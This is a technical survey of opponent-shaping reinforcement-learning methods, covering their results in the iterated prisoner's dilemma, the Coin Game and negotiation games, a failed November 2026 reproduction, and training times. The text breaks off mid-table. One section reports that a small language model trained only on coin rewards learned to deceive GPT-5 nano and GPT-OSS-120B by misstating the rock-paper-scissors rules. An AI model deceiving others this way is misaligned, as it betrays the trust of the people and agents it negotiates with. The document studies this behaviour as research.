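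The theorem also can't explain why trained agents end up cooperating. Permanent mutual defection is a deterministic Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so Advantage Alignment preserves it just as it preserves tit-for-tat. The ordinary policy gradient preserves even randomised equilibria on average, yet naive learners, who use it, still end up defecting. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* instead looks for the explanation in a critic that lags behind the changing policies.

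## What do the trained agents do in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game?

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with any of the three methods play something close to tit-for-tat, according to the methods' developers. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the results for LOQA and Advantage Alignment, and 11 of their 12 training runs failed. They didn't test Best Response Shaping or check the published Coin Game scores for LOQA and Advantage Alignment. In the developers' own Coin Game experiments, LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to an opponent that always defects.

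### Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma

The three experiments use the same number of training runs but differ in almost every other way. Each run has its own seed, the number that determines the program's random choices.

| | Best Response Shaping | LOQA | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds per game | 6 | 50 | 16 |
| Discount factor | none | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| What the agent remembers | last round | last round | whole game |
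| Form of the policy | two-layer network | five numbers | recurrent network |
| Past agents as opponents | no | no | yes |
| Seeds | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the Best Response Shaping experiment, Aghajohari and colleagues trained the agent against the exact tree search and against itself. It learned to cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's last move. Because it sees only the outcome of the previous round, it can't tell when it has reached the sixth round, so it can't learn to defect there.

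For LOQA, Aghajohari and colleagues plot the agents' probability of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes. The pattern resembles tit-for-tat, but the probabilities stay short of 0 and 1. They suggest this is partly because a softmax can't give any action a probability of exactly 1. That can only be an indirect cause, since the softmax describes the modelled opponent and the plot shows the agent's own policy. They also suggest that once games turn into unbroken mutual cooperation, the agents become less likely to retaliate. If this second explanation is right, the result depends on when training stops, which the paper gives as 4,500 iterations in the text and 7,000 in the plot's caption.

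Duque and colleagues write that Advantage Alignment agents "consistently" reach a policy that resembles tit-for-tat. Their plot shows how often the agents cooperate after each outcome of the previous round, averaged over ten seeds. But the network has a memory of the whole game, so the plot also averages over everything that happened before that round. For example, an agent can track the round number and might learn to defect in round 16, when nobody can retaliate. That would lower the cooperation rate after mutual cooperation by only about 7 percentage points, which would be easy to miss.

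### How close to tit-for-tat is close enough?

Whether imperfect probabilities matter depends on the opponent. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and after it has defected. An opponent who looks one round ahead does better by cooperating than by defecting if $p-q$ exceeds a threshold of about 0.50 to 0.56, depending on which of the three discount factors applies. For an agent with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the difference is 0.8, well above the threshold.

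However, two such agents do badly together. If each cooperates with probability $x$ in one round, each cooperates with probability $q+(p-q)x$ in the next. In a long game this settles at

$$x=\frac{q}{1-p+q},$$

which is only 50% for these two agents, because each accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. Raising $p$ to 0.99 lifts the rate to 91%. Raising $q$ to 0.3 instead lifts it to 75%, and the gap between $p$ and $q$ is still 0.6, so defecting still doesn't pay.

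LOQA's weaker retaliation isn't necessarily a flaw, because some forgiveness helps two imperfect agents recover from mistakes, as long as the gap stays above roughly one half. The LOLA paper reports average rewards for the prisoner's dilemma, which show how well the agents do together, but none of these three papers does.

### The failed reproductions of November 2026

Lee and colleagues wanted to enter existing methods in a tournament against their own method, DUOS, which learns its update rule from experience. Before admitting a method, they checked whether their version of it, run with new seeds, reproduced a result from the method's original paper. They wrote down nearly all the checks and pass rules in advance. LOQA had to match its published policy in at least two of three runs.

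| Method and settings | Runs that matched |
|---|---|
| LOQA, settings from the paper | 1 of 3 |
| LOQA, settings from the released code | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment, usual payoffs | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment, all payoffs raised by 1.5 | 0 of 3 |

They excluded both methods from the tournament.

The number of runs is small, especially for LOQA. One of its three runs matched, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 1% to 91%. A method that worked in 80% of runs would still fail the two-of-three rule about one time in ten. Advantage Alignment's six failures are stronger evidence. If both payoff versions are counted as one experiment, the interval is 0 to 46%, which is hard to reconcile with "consistently".

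It's also unclear how far the failed policies were from the plots they had to match. Lee and colleagues name those plots, but they give no numerical tolerance and don't show the policies that failed. Given how much small changes in $p$ matter, a near miss would mean something very different from a collapse into constant defection. According to the notes to the LOQA code, the published LOQA plots are averages over ten seeds, so they can look like tit-for-tat even if some runs don't.

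Some other methods did pass the checks. LOLA and M-FOS both reproduced their published results in the prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocator, a method that rewards an agent for reciprocating, also did so in all eight runs with its released code, but it failed in all eight runs with the formula printed in its paper. A similar difference between paper and code could explain some of the Advantage Alignment failures.

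Duque and colleagues released code for Advantage Alignment in other games, but not for the prisoner's dilemma. Lee and colleagues first adapted the loss function from that code, and when that failed, they rebuilt the method on top of the LOQA code. They don't say which of the competing weightings of past advantages the rebuilt version used, although Duque and colleagues write that one of them works better in practice. The two methods' failures aren't independent, because an error in how the shared LOQA code ran could have affected both. Aghajohari and colleagues warn in their notes that newer versions of the software libraries might break the code, though this would more likely stop a run than change the learned policy without anyone noticing.

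The payoffs are another possible cause. Duque and colleagues don't print the ones they used, so Lee and colleagues tried two versions. Adding 1.5 to every payoff leaves every advantage unchanged once the critic has learned the new values. The shift matters mainly at the start of training, because it raises the average of the four usual payoffs from −1.5 to zero, which is roughly what an untrained critic would predict.

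Multiplying the payoffs would have been a more useful test. Doubling them would strengthen the shaping term as much as raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.6, which could determine whether the agent learns to reward cooperation or to defect. Lee and colleagues report no such runs, so if the original experiment used larger payoffs, their attempts could have failed for that reason alone.

The LOQA failures are harder to explain, because the code is public. The command in the notes to the code has the same batch size, learning rates, game length and exploration rate as the paper. The "paper" and "code" settings probably differ in defaults that the command doesn't mention, or in the length of training. It seems quite plausible that the length of training mattered, given the 4,500 and 7,000 iterations and the decline in retaliation late in training.

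Lee and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since DUOS came first in the tournament and they had excluded two rivals that might have beaten it. Nor were they entirely consistent, because SHAPER, the method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, also passed its prisoner's dilemma check in only one of three runs, yet they admitted it with a warning because it fell only slightly short. On the other hand, entering broken versions of LOQA and Advantage Alignment would have made DUOS look better than leaving them out. Lee and colleagues also fixed the rules beforehand and tried several versions of each method, so they don't seem to have been looking for a failure.

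The LOQA and Advantage Alignment teams don't seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026. Rerunning LOQA with the original ten seeds and library versions would show whether the released code still produces the published plot. The Advantage Alignment team would have to release the payoffs and code before anyone could do the same check. Until then, the LOQA result looks achievable but perhaps unreliable, and the Advantage Alignment result in this game has no independent support.

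### Scores in the Coin Game

The developers evaluate Coin Game agents in a league, where the trained agents play one another and a few fixed strategies without learning further. These strategies include Always Defect, which takes the shortest path to every coin, and Always Cooperate, which goes only for coins of its own colour. A reciprocal agent should do well against itself and Always Cooperate, and lose little to Always Defect.

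These are the average rewards per step on the three-by-three grid. The LOQA scores come from the LOQA paper and the others from the Best Response Shaping paper.

| Agent | Against itself | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always Cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 |

The LOQA and Best Response Shaping leagues seem similar enough for a rough comparison. Always Cooperate gets 0.35 against itself in the first and 0.34 in the second, and POLA gets −0.03 against Always Defect in both. But the LOQA league has ten seeds of each trained agent, while the Best Response Shaping league has three seeds of its own agent and six of POLA, with 32 games for each pairing.

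Best Response Shaping agents cooperate with each other almost perfectly, but they lose more to Always Defect than LOQA and POLA agents do. They average −0.11 points per step against it, or −5.5 over a 50-step game. Over the same number of steps, LOQA loses 2.5 points, POLA loses 1.5, and Always Cooperate loses 15.5.

A player loses 2 points when its opponent takes its coin, so LOQA loses little more than it would from one theft. An agent that starts out cooperating can hardly avoid losing about this much before it learns that its opponent defects. Tit-for-tat also loses a point to a constant defector in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. POLA may therefore lose less partly because it is less likely to cooperate at first, which would also help explain why it does worse against itself.

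The LOQA league also includes M-FOS. This comparison is doubtful because the agents in the league have finished training, so M-FOS has no learning opponent to influence. *Best Response Shaping*, also by Aghajohari and colleagues, left out M-FOS because it "changes the game" and isn't comparable to a method that learns a single policy. A month later, *LOQA* included it without discussing that objection.

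The LOQA paper also gives two sets of training settings for this game. The main text lists a discount factor of 0.7, batches of 8,192 games and two hours of training, while the appendix lists a discount factor of 0.96, batches of 512 games and 15 minutes of training. Aghajohari and colleagues explain that the smaller batch let them train ten seeds faster, but they don't explain why the discount factors differ.

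Suppose an agent steals a coin and the other agent retaliates two steps later by stealing one back, a loss of 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.7, that loss counts as 0.98 points, slightly less than the 1 point gained from the theft. With 0.96, it counts as 1.84 points. Agents could still learn reciprocity with the lower value if retaliation came faster or lasted longer, but 0.96 seems more likely to be the value used for the league results. POLA and Best Response Shaping also used 0.96.

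### Advantage Alignment and the size of the penalty

Duque and colleagues put their agents in a league with LOQA, POLA, M-FOS, the two fixed strategies and a random player. They trained ten seeds of Advantage Alignment and played each against ten seeds of every other trained agent. They describe the results as similar to LOQA's: the agents cooperate with themselves and with Always Cooperate, and Always Defect doesn't exploit them.

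Games in this league last 16 steps, so the scores against Always Defect are hard to compare with those from 50-step games. A shorter game makes the same reciprocal policy look easier to exploit, because the early losses are averaged over fewer steps. If an agent loses 2 points before it starts to retaliate and breaks even afterwards, it averages −0.04 per step over 50 steps but −0.125 over 16.

The rules may differ too. Duque and colleagues write that a player loses 3 points when the opponent takes a coin of its colour, while the other papers use a loss of 2. If they used 3, they made the dilemma easier to solve, because a player who leaves the other's coin alone would still give up 1 point but would spare the other player a loss of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change would lower the gap between $p$ and $q$ at which cooperation starts to earn more than defection from about 0.52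 to 0.35. Two players who take every coin would also lose an average of a quarter of a point each per coin.

It may be an error in the text, perhaps carried over from the −3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise the comparison with LOQA would be odd, because LOQA agents trained with the usual penalty would be tested with different rewards. Scores between pairs of unconditional cooperators can't show which penalty was used, because these players never incur it.

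### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

Always Defect is easy to guard against because it never changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row gets −3 in each of the first two rounds against Always Defect and −2 in each round afterwards. Over 50 rounds it averages −2.04, so it looks almost unexploitable. But an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers the retaliation, and averages −0.5 per round while the player averages −2.

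Aghajohari and colleagues therefore added an opponent that searches for such weaknesses. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that led to high returns. The simulations include the actual agent, so they show how it would react to a theft before the opponent commits one. The opponent's play approximates a best response to the agent.

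Against Best Response Shaping agents, the tree-search opponent cooperated throughout, and both players scored about as much as two unconditional cooperators. Against POLA, the opponent earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating, so POLA was exploitable even though it scored better than Best Response Shaping against Always Defect.

The six POLA runs produced two kinds of agent. Two agents exploited Always Cooperate and other POLA agents but couldn't cooperate with themselves. The tree-search opponent didn't outscore these two, but their games with it weren't cooperative either. The other four cooperated with themselves but could be exploited by the search and by the first two. POLA's average of 0.23 against itself doesn't show this difference.

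Games between the two methods' agents suggest why the search played differently against them. Aghajohari and colleagues counted taking the other player's coin as defection and estimated how often each agent cooperated in different situations.

| Situation | Best Response Shaping cooperates | POLA cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 99.6% | 56% |
| After the opponent cooperates | 99% | 87% |
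| After the opponent defects | 26% | 14% |
| After the agent cooperates and the opponent defects | 16% | 69% |

When POLA had just cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperated again 69% of the time, compared with 16% for Best Response Shaping agents. Over all cases in which the opponent defected, POLA cooperated less often than Best Response Shaping agents, but many of those cases come from games in which POLA was already defecting.

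In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection must lower the agent's next probability of cooperating by about 50 percentage points to be unprofitable for an opponent who looks one move ahead. In the Coin Game, a defection would lower POLA's probability by only 31 points, even if POLA always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Best Response Shaping agents lower theirs by more than 80 points. The threshold is only a rough guide here because the Coin Game isn't a simple series of rounds, but the difference between the agents is large.

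The POLA figure of 69% comes from only 72 cases, because Best Response Shaping agents rarely defected against a cooperating POLA agent. POLA agents defected against a cooperating Best Response Shaping agent 950 times. The 72 cases probably come mostly from the four more cooperative POLA agents, so they provide little evidence about the other two.

The tree-search test also somewhat favours Best Response Shaping, because its agents trained against an approximate best response and POLA's didn't. The search showed that POLA agents have a weakness by earning more against them than a cooperator would. It found no such weakness in Best Response Shaping agents, but a longer or better search might. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that the best response to their agents "is indeed full cooperation".

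Still, an opponent that searches for the best reply is a much harder test than Always Defect. The later LOQA and Advantage Alignment papers don't report games against such an opponent, so we don't know whether their agents share POLA's weakness.

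## How do the agents behave in negotiation?

In a negotiation, players can cooperate by degrees, asking for a little more or a little less, whereas in the Coin Game they either take a coin or leave it. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a simplified negotiation game with continuous proposals. Their agents learned to trade with each other and to hold out against an opponent who always asks for everything. In November 2025, Piche and colleagues applied the method to language models and got similar behaviour in most of their runs, including in a game that requires players to talk.

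### The original game and three changes

The game comes from *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which built on earlier negotiation tasks. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value between 0 and 10 for one unit of each type. The agents take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reach the turn limit without agreeing, both get nothing.

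The turn limit on a negotiation varies randomly between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit of 10, the agent that moved first could stall and then make a lopsided last offer, and the other agent had to accept it or get nothing.

Duque and colleagues made three changes:

- Both players see both sets of values. Advantage Alignment trains with a critic for the opponent's rewards, which would have given it an unfair edge over PPO if the values were secret.
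- Each round is a single pair of simultaneous proposals, with no counteroffers.
- Every round pays something, so nobody has to agree to anything.

Let $v_a$ be the agent's value for an item, and let $p_a$ and $p_o$ be the agent's and the opponent's proposals, each between 0 and 5. The agent's reward from that item is

$$r_a=\frac{p_a\,v_a}{\max(5,\;p_a+p_o)} .$$

If the proposals add up to more than 5, the players share the item in proportion to what they asked for. Without the 5 in the denominator, only the ratio of the proposals would matter, and two players who each asked for 1 would get the same shares as two who each asked for 5.

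In a single round, asking for more of an item never lowers a player's own reward, so a purely self-interested player asks for 5 of everything.

### The dilemma in numbers

In the experiments every item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Take two items with the values in opposite order. Cooperating means asking for 5 of the preferred item and 1 of the other, and defecting means asking for 5 of both. If both cooperate, each gets $5\times5/6$ from its preferred item and $1\times1/6$ from the other, or 4.33 in total. The four outcomes, with the agent's reward first, are these:

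| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| Agent defects | 4.67, 2.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

This is a mild prisoner's dilemma. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.33 whatever the other does and lowers the other's by 1.67, five times as much. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, the harm is only twice the gain. With a discount factor of 0.96, an opponent who looks one round ahead will cooperate if defecting would lower the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 52 under the usual payoffs. Even quite inconsistent reciprocity should therefore be enough to make the opponent cooperate.

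Asking for 1 of the less valuable item also isn't the best form of cooperation, because two players who ask for 0 get 5 each. Judging by the published scores, the fixed cooperator in the experiments may have asked for 0, although Duque and colleagues describe it as asking for 1. They report that against constant defection, Always Cooperate averages 0.25 and Always Defect 0.30. If the scores are rewards per item divided by 5, Always Defect would get 0.30 based on the table above, and Always Cooperate would get 0.27 by asking for 1 or exactly 0.25 by asking for 0.

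Either way, an unconditional cooperator loses little by being exploited compared with mutual defection, so an agent's own score against Always Defect is a poor test of whether it resists exploitation. The defector's score is a better test, because the defector gets 0.30 against an agent that defects back and 0.47 or 0.55 against an unconditional cooperator, depending on the version of the cooperator.

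### The league

Duque and colleagues trained agents with Advantage Alignment, ordinary PPO, and PPO on the sum of the two players' rewards, using ten seeds for each method. All the agents played one another and the two fixed strategies.

Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for every item, so they did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on summed rewards cooperated and earned a lot among themselves, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. The summed-reward agents never learned to stop cooperating in response. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and didn't let Always Defect exploit them.

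The agents don't quite play tit-for-tat, though. In Duque and colleagues' sample game, both Advantage Alignment agents open by defecting and then concede more and more over the following rounds. Two strict tit-for-tat players who both opened by defecting would defect forever, so these agents must be answering small concessions with larger ones. The greedy opening makes sense because the shaping term is zero in the first round and the ordinary policy gradient favours asking for 5.

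Because training was unstable, the league uses the checkpoint with the best return from each run instead of the last one. The results therefore show how well Advantage Alignment can perform at some point in a run, but that performance may not last. Stopping training at a fixed time might produce a worse agent.

Selecting for the highest return probably doesn't explain the resistance to defectors. The return seems to have come from games between similar agents, where selection would favour agents that cooperate a lot, and an unconditional cooperator would score as well as a reciprocal one. But the selection could make cooperation look more reliable than it was. Lee and colleagues left negotiation out of their reproductions, so there is no outside check on this.

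### How much bargaining is left?

As in real bargaining, the players in the simplified game want different things, so both can gain from trade, and each would still like a bit more than its share. The game leaves out hidden values, offers and counteroffers, and the right to refuse a deal.

Losing the right to refuse probably matters most. In the original game, self-interested agents bargained fairly well without opponent shaping. Cao and colleagues found that when such agents exchanged proposals, each got more than half of the total value available to it. Between the first proposal and the final deal, one agent lowered its demand by 0.24 and the other by 0.18, on a scale where 1 means getting everything. When a pair could exchange both proposals and free-form messages, it earned 87% of the best possible joint reward.

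In that game, the other player can turn down a greedy proposal, but in the simplified version the proposal takes effect at once. Duque and colleagues thus turned a game in which selfish agents do reasonably well into one in which they do badly. This is a sensible way to create a social dilemma with continuous actions, and the results show that Advantage Alignment can handle such dilemmas. They provide little evidence about whether the method would improve on ordinary training in a negotiation where players can reject offers.

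The original experiments also tested whether agents would learn to communicate. Besides proposals, the agents could send non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols, which economists call cheap talk. Self-interested agents made no use of this channel. When it was the only one open, they got 75% of the best joint reward, about the same as the 77% they got with no communication. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards reached 99% with the same channel.

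Cao and colleagues suspected that the selfish agents failed partly because they played each game in isolation. If the same players met again, one could punish the other for lying, which would give both a reason to tell the truth. Piche and colleagues later built such a repeated game, although their agents already knew how to talk.

### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would fail in the same way as small networks. There was some reason to hope they wouldn't, because models trained on human text tend to start out fairly cooperative. They fine-tuned the small open models Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (8 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Each game lasted ten rounds.

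The first game is a text version of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt calls the two actions A and B and never names the game, so that a model can't simply recall what it has read about the dilemma.

Split No-Comm is a text version of Duque and colleagues' negotiation game. The players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and each type is worth 1 or 10 per item to each player. The values are public and add up to the same total for both players. In every round, one type is worth more to the first player, another is worth more to the second, and the third is worth the same to both.

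Trust-and-Split brings back private information and communication. Two players divide ten coins. Each gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. A player holding rock can't tell which value applies, because the other player is equally likely to hold paper or scissors, so the players need to communicate. Each sends one message, with the order alternating between rounds, and then both submit proposals simultaneously. If they ask for more than ten coins in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The software then reveals both hands and both proposals, so each player can see whether the other lied before the next round.

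The payoff rules give the following average rewards per round, if every permitted combination of values is equally likely and defecting means asking for everything:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

In Trust-and-Split, greed gains a player only 2.5 points per round on average and costs the other 25.

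These figures assume that the players are honest about their hands. If a defector can also convince a cooperator with the winning hand that it has lost, the cooperator asks for nothing in any round and gets nothing, while the defector's average rises only from 52.5 to 55.

### What ordinary training does

The naive learner in these experiments uses a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common method for training language models on rewards. The model plays a batch of games, and training makes it more likely to produce the texts that preceded above-average returns.

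Every language model became greedy in every game, as naive learners with small networks do. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started badly and became greedy without first improving. So a cooperative start at most delayed the outcome.

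In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models reported their hands truthfully but still proposed taking all ten coins. Being truthful doesn't lower a player's payoff when both players will propose taking everything regardless of the other's message.

Lying did appear when the other player took messages seriously. Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen 2.5 model against GPT-5 nano, a closed OpenAI model that stayed fixed. The trained model did poorly at first but began to pull ahead after about 150 training steps, and the gap kept widening. One of its tricks was to misstate which hand beats which, claim the high-value role and ask for a matching share of the coins, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim.

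The same thing happened with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with published weights. In the game that Piche and colleagues print, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was deceiving it. However, they had set its reasoning effort to "low", and it might have caught a false claim about the rules of rock-paper-scissors if it had reasoned for longer.

The experiments show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to deceive a much larger one when it is rewarded only for coins and never told to lie. Piche and colleagues overstated the results when they first described them as showing that even state-of-the-art closed models are exploitable. GPT-5 nano was the smallest model of its generation, and they could afford only one run against it, which cost about $300 in fees. Neither of the two victims had been trained in this game, while their opponent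 trained against them for hundreds of steps.

### Adapting Advantage Alignment to text

Advantage Alignment fits into GRPO with few changes. The main difficulty is estimating the advantages without a critic. GRPO normally generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Doing this at every round of a ten-round game would require branching from each position, so the number of games would grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

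Piche and colleagues instead compare complete games within groups that share a random seed. Games in a group have the same item values or hands in each round, so differences in return come from what the players did. They compare the return from each round onwards, and give every token the agent wrote in a round the same modified advantage.

The agents train in self-play, with one set of parameters for both roles. In half of the games, the opponent is an earlier version of the agent. These versions take little storage because Piche and colleagues use LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the total.

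Piche and colleagues tuned the weight $\beta$ of the shaping term by trying 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and choosing the smallest value that reliably kept training away from greedy play. This was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.0 in Split No-Comm and 2.0 in Trust-and-Split. When $\beta$ was too large, agents could increase the shaping term by lowering their own returns.

The way advantages are estimated may explain this. In the original derivation, the agent's past advantages depend only on what has already happened, so its current move can't change them. Here each past advantage uses the whole return that followed, up to the end of the game, and the agent's current move affects part of that return. If a move lowers both players' later returns below the group average, both factors in the product become negative, so the product is positive and training reinforces a move that hurt both players. A small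 $\beta$ keeps this effect weaker than the ordinary incentive to increase the agent's own reward. A better fix might be to leave the later rewards out of the past advantages, although without a critic that would also omit the long-term effects of earlier moves.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced a model-free alternative, ShapeLLM, in October 2025. It updates a small Gemma model only after several episodes in which the model observes its co-player learning. In repeated matrix games, the model learned both to exploit naive learners and to steer them towards coordination.

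### Cooperation and resistance to greed

Piche and colleagues trained Advantage Alignment agents with eight random seeds in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents play tit-for-tat. They average close to 3 points per round with each other, and against a constant defector they lose only the first round. Over ten rounds, they would average 0.9 points per round against that defector, compared with 1.0 for mutual defection.

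This is a second experiment in which Advantage Alignment produced tit-for-tat, so it is relevant to the failed reproductions of November 2026. It is weak independent support, because Duque, Aghajohari and Courville worked on both papers, and because a language model trained on text about reciprocity starts much closer to tit-for-tat than a randomly initialized network does. But Piche and colleagues have published their code, which makes this version easier to check.

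In Split No-Comm, the agents reach about 86% of the payoff for full cooperation. Two greedy players already get about 65%, so the agents achieve roughly 60% of the possible improvement over greed. Failed runs account for much of the shortfall, since six fully cooperative runs and two greedy ones would average 91%. The agents' own scores fall only slightly against a constant defector, but even an unconditional cooperator wouldn't lose much here, as in Duque and colleagues' version.

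It isn't clear how forgiving these agents are. Piche and colleagues first described the policy as similar to grim trigger, a strategy that answers a single defection with permanent defection. The revised paper includes a game in which the agent defects for two rounds after its opponent does and then cooperates again, but a single game can't show which behavior is more typical. Both kinds of policy keep a defector from profiting, though grim trigger would be much worse at recovering from a misunderstanding.

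Because the players in Trust-and-Split have to talk, Piche and colleagues could not write fixed strategies by hand, so they trained the opponents instead. Ordinary GRPO produced defectors, and GRPO with summed rewards produced cooperators, which got the maximum reward with each other but lost badly to the defectors. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with the cooperators and with each other, and almost always defected against the defectors. They asked for nearly ten coins when they held the winning hand and nearly none when they held the losing hand.

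One printed game shows the pattern. In round 6, Bob asks for all ten coins although they are worth less to him than to Alice, the Advantage Alignment agent. Alice does the same to him in round 7. Bob asks for nothing in round 8, and in round 9 Alice, who holds the losing hand, lets him have the coins. Piche and colleagues also played with the agents and found that the agents coped with different ways of describing a hand, but report no numbers for this.

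### An opponent trained to exploit the agents

In the most convincing test, Piche and colleagues repeated the attack used on GPT-5 nano, this time training a new GRPO agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split. The new agent failed to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate, which was the best it could do against an agent that retaliates. This result is an average over six runs, each with a different Advantage Alignment agent.

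Duque and colleagues had reported no such test for their negotiation game. The new agent's training method had taught another model to lie to GPT-5 nano, and lying would have benefited the new agent here too if the Advantage Alignment agent had been easy to deceive.

Piche and colleagues tested only the six Advantage Alignment agents with the highest joint payoffs, leaving out the two greedy ones. Greedy agents are also hard to exploit, so this choice affects the finding about cooperation more than the one about robustness. The new agents may also have missed exploits that a longer search would find. Some exploits are too small to show up in an average. For example, a player can safely defect in the last round of a ten-round game, but in Trust-and-Split this adds only about 2.5 points to a total of 500.

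### Where it fails, and what remains untested

About a quarter of the training runs didn't work. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended up always defecting. In Split No-Comm, two stayed at the payoff for constant defection and a third seed drifted slightly below the maximum. One seed was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues attribute the bad runs to a mismatch between the program that generates the text and the one that computes the updates, which came to assign different probabilities to the same text. The updates got worse, the model's language drifted, and it began to break the required answer format. If this is the whole explanation, better training software would fix the problem, and the failures are weak evidence about Advantage Alignment itself. But a mismatch that develops late in a run could also be a symptom of training that was already going wrong,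 and they don't report an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

Reciprocity is also much easier in these games than in most negotiations. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so an agent always finds out whether it was deceived and can respond in the next round. In a real negotiation, a buyer may never learn what the seller would have accepted. An agent that can't tell a lie from an honest disagreement has to choose between punishing honest partners and leaving liars unpunished, and neither this game nor Duque and colleagues' version tests that choice. The two players again cannot reject an offer, and each sends only one message per round. Piche and colleagues name larger groups and more complex games as future work.

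All the trained models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or 2025. A stronger model might start with better defences against lies, or learn to lie better. Greed may well persist in stronger models given the same kind of training, since the incentive behind it doesn't depend on model size, but these experiments didn't test that.

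## Why do these methods scale better than LOLA, and how far has that been shown?

LOQA and Advantage Alignment need less computation per update than LOLA because they learn from games the players have already played, while LOLA-style methods also have to simulate the opponent's training and differentiate through it. This reduction follows directly from the algorithms, but whether the methods still produce cooperation in larger games has to be tested. The main evidence comes from three tests run by the methods' own developers: larger Coin Game boards, a harvesting game with seven players, and a simulation of climate investment with up to twenty.

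### The cost of one update

POLA is the clearest example of the older approach. For each update to the agent, it copies the opponent, plays a batch of games against the copy and updates the copy with one gradient step. It repeats this with a new batch of games for each further step. It then plays a final batch and backpropagates through all the copy's steps to find out how the agent should change. This gives the agent one gradient step, and the process restarts with a fresh copy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that running the process to convergence often takes a very large number of games, plus memory for the opponent's steps.

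More processors can speed up the games within a batch, but the look-ahead steps must run one after another. Because the software stores every step, two look-ahead steps take roughly three times as much memory as an ordinary policy gradient on the same batch. Aghajohari and colleagues argued in *Best Response Shaping* that complex opponents need more look-ahead steps. Each of those steps also takes more computing resources.

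LOQA plays one batch and never simulates the opponent's learning. Aghajohari and colleagues describe its complexity as that of a standard REINFORCE estimator. This is nearly right, but their version of loaded DiCE also relates each step of a game to every later step, or 1,225 pairs in a 50-step game. Each pair only requires combining a few numbers, so the network doesn't have to process the game again.

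Advantage Alignment removes this too. Once the critics have estimated both players' advantages, computing the shaping term takes a few arithmetic operations per step. Most of the extra computation compared with ordinary training goes to the critic for the opponent's rewards, which LOQA also needs.

Best Response Shaping avoids the opponent's learning steps but requires simulations instead. If the software plays out its 16 four-step continuations for each of the detective's four possible moves, every real step requires 256 simulated steps. Both the detective's and the agent's updates need these simulations.

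The table uses the published Coin Game settings and assumes that Best Response Shaping plays 128 games for each of its three updates.

| Method | Play needed for one training iteration | What the software differentiates through |
|---|---|---|
| POLA | 1.2 million games | The opponent's simulated learning steps |
| Best Response Shaping | 384 games and about 3.3 million simulated steps | The detective and its simulations |
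| LOQA | 512 or 8,192 games | A softmax containing the opponent's recorded return |
| Advantage Alignment | 512 games | The agent's own action probabilities |

These figures exaggerate POLA's disadvantage, because one POLA iteration contains 200 gradient steps for the agent and can change its policy much more than one LOQA iteration can. POLA plays 6,000 games per gradient step, fewer than LOQA's larger batch contains. Running time is therefore a fairer measure than games per iteration.

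Gradient noise is harder to compare. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that LOQA's gradient varies less because it contains no second derivative. That seems right, but LOQA still multiplies a noisy advantage by a noisy gradient, and Advantage Alignment multiplies two players' noisy advantages. To reduce variance on larger boards, the LOQA team used batches of 2,048 games, four times as many as in their runs for the small-board league. Neither the LOQA paper nor the Advantage Alignment paper reports measurements of gradient variance or memory use, so the argument that these methods reduce both is based on the structure of the algorithms.

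The reduced computation matters most for large networks. Piche and colleagues chose Advantage Alignment for their language models partly because it scales well computationally. A POLA-style method would have had to play a new batch of ten-round text games against a temporarily updated model at every look-ahead step, then differentiate through that update.

### Training times

The developers report the following training times. The A100 and the L40S are both Nvidia data-centre processors.

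| Method | Game | Stated time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
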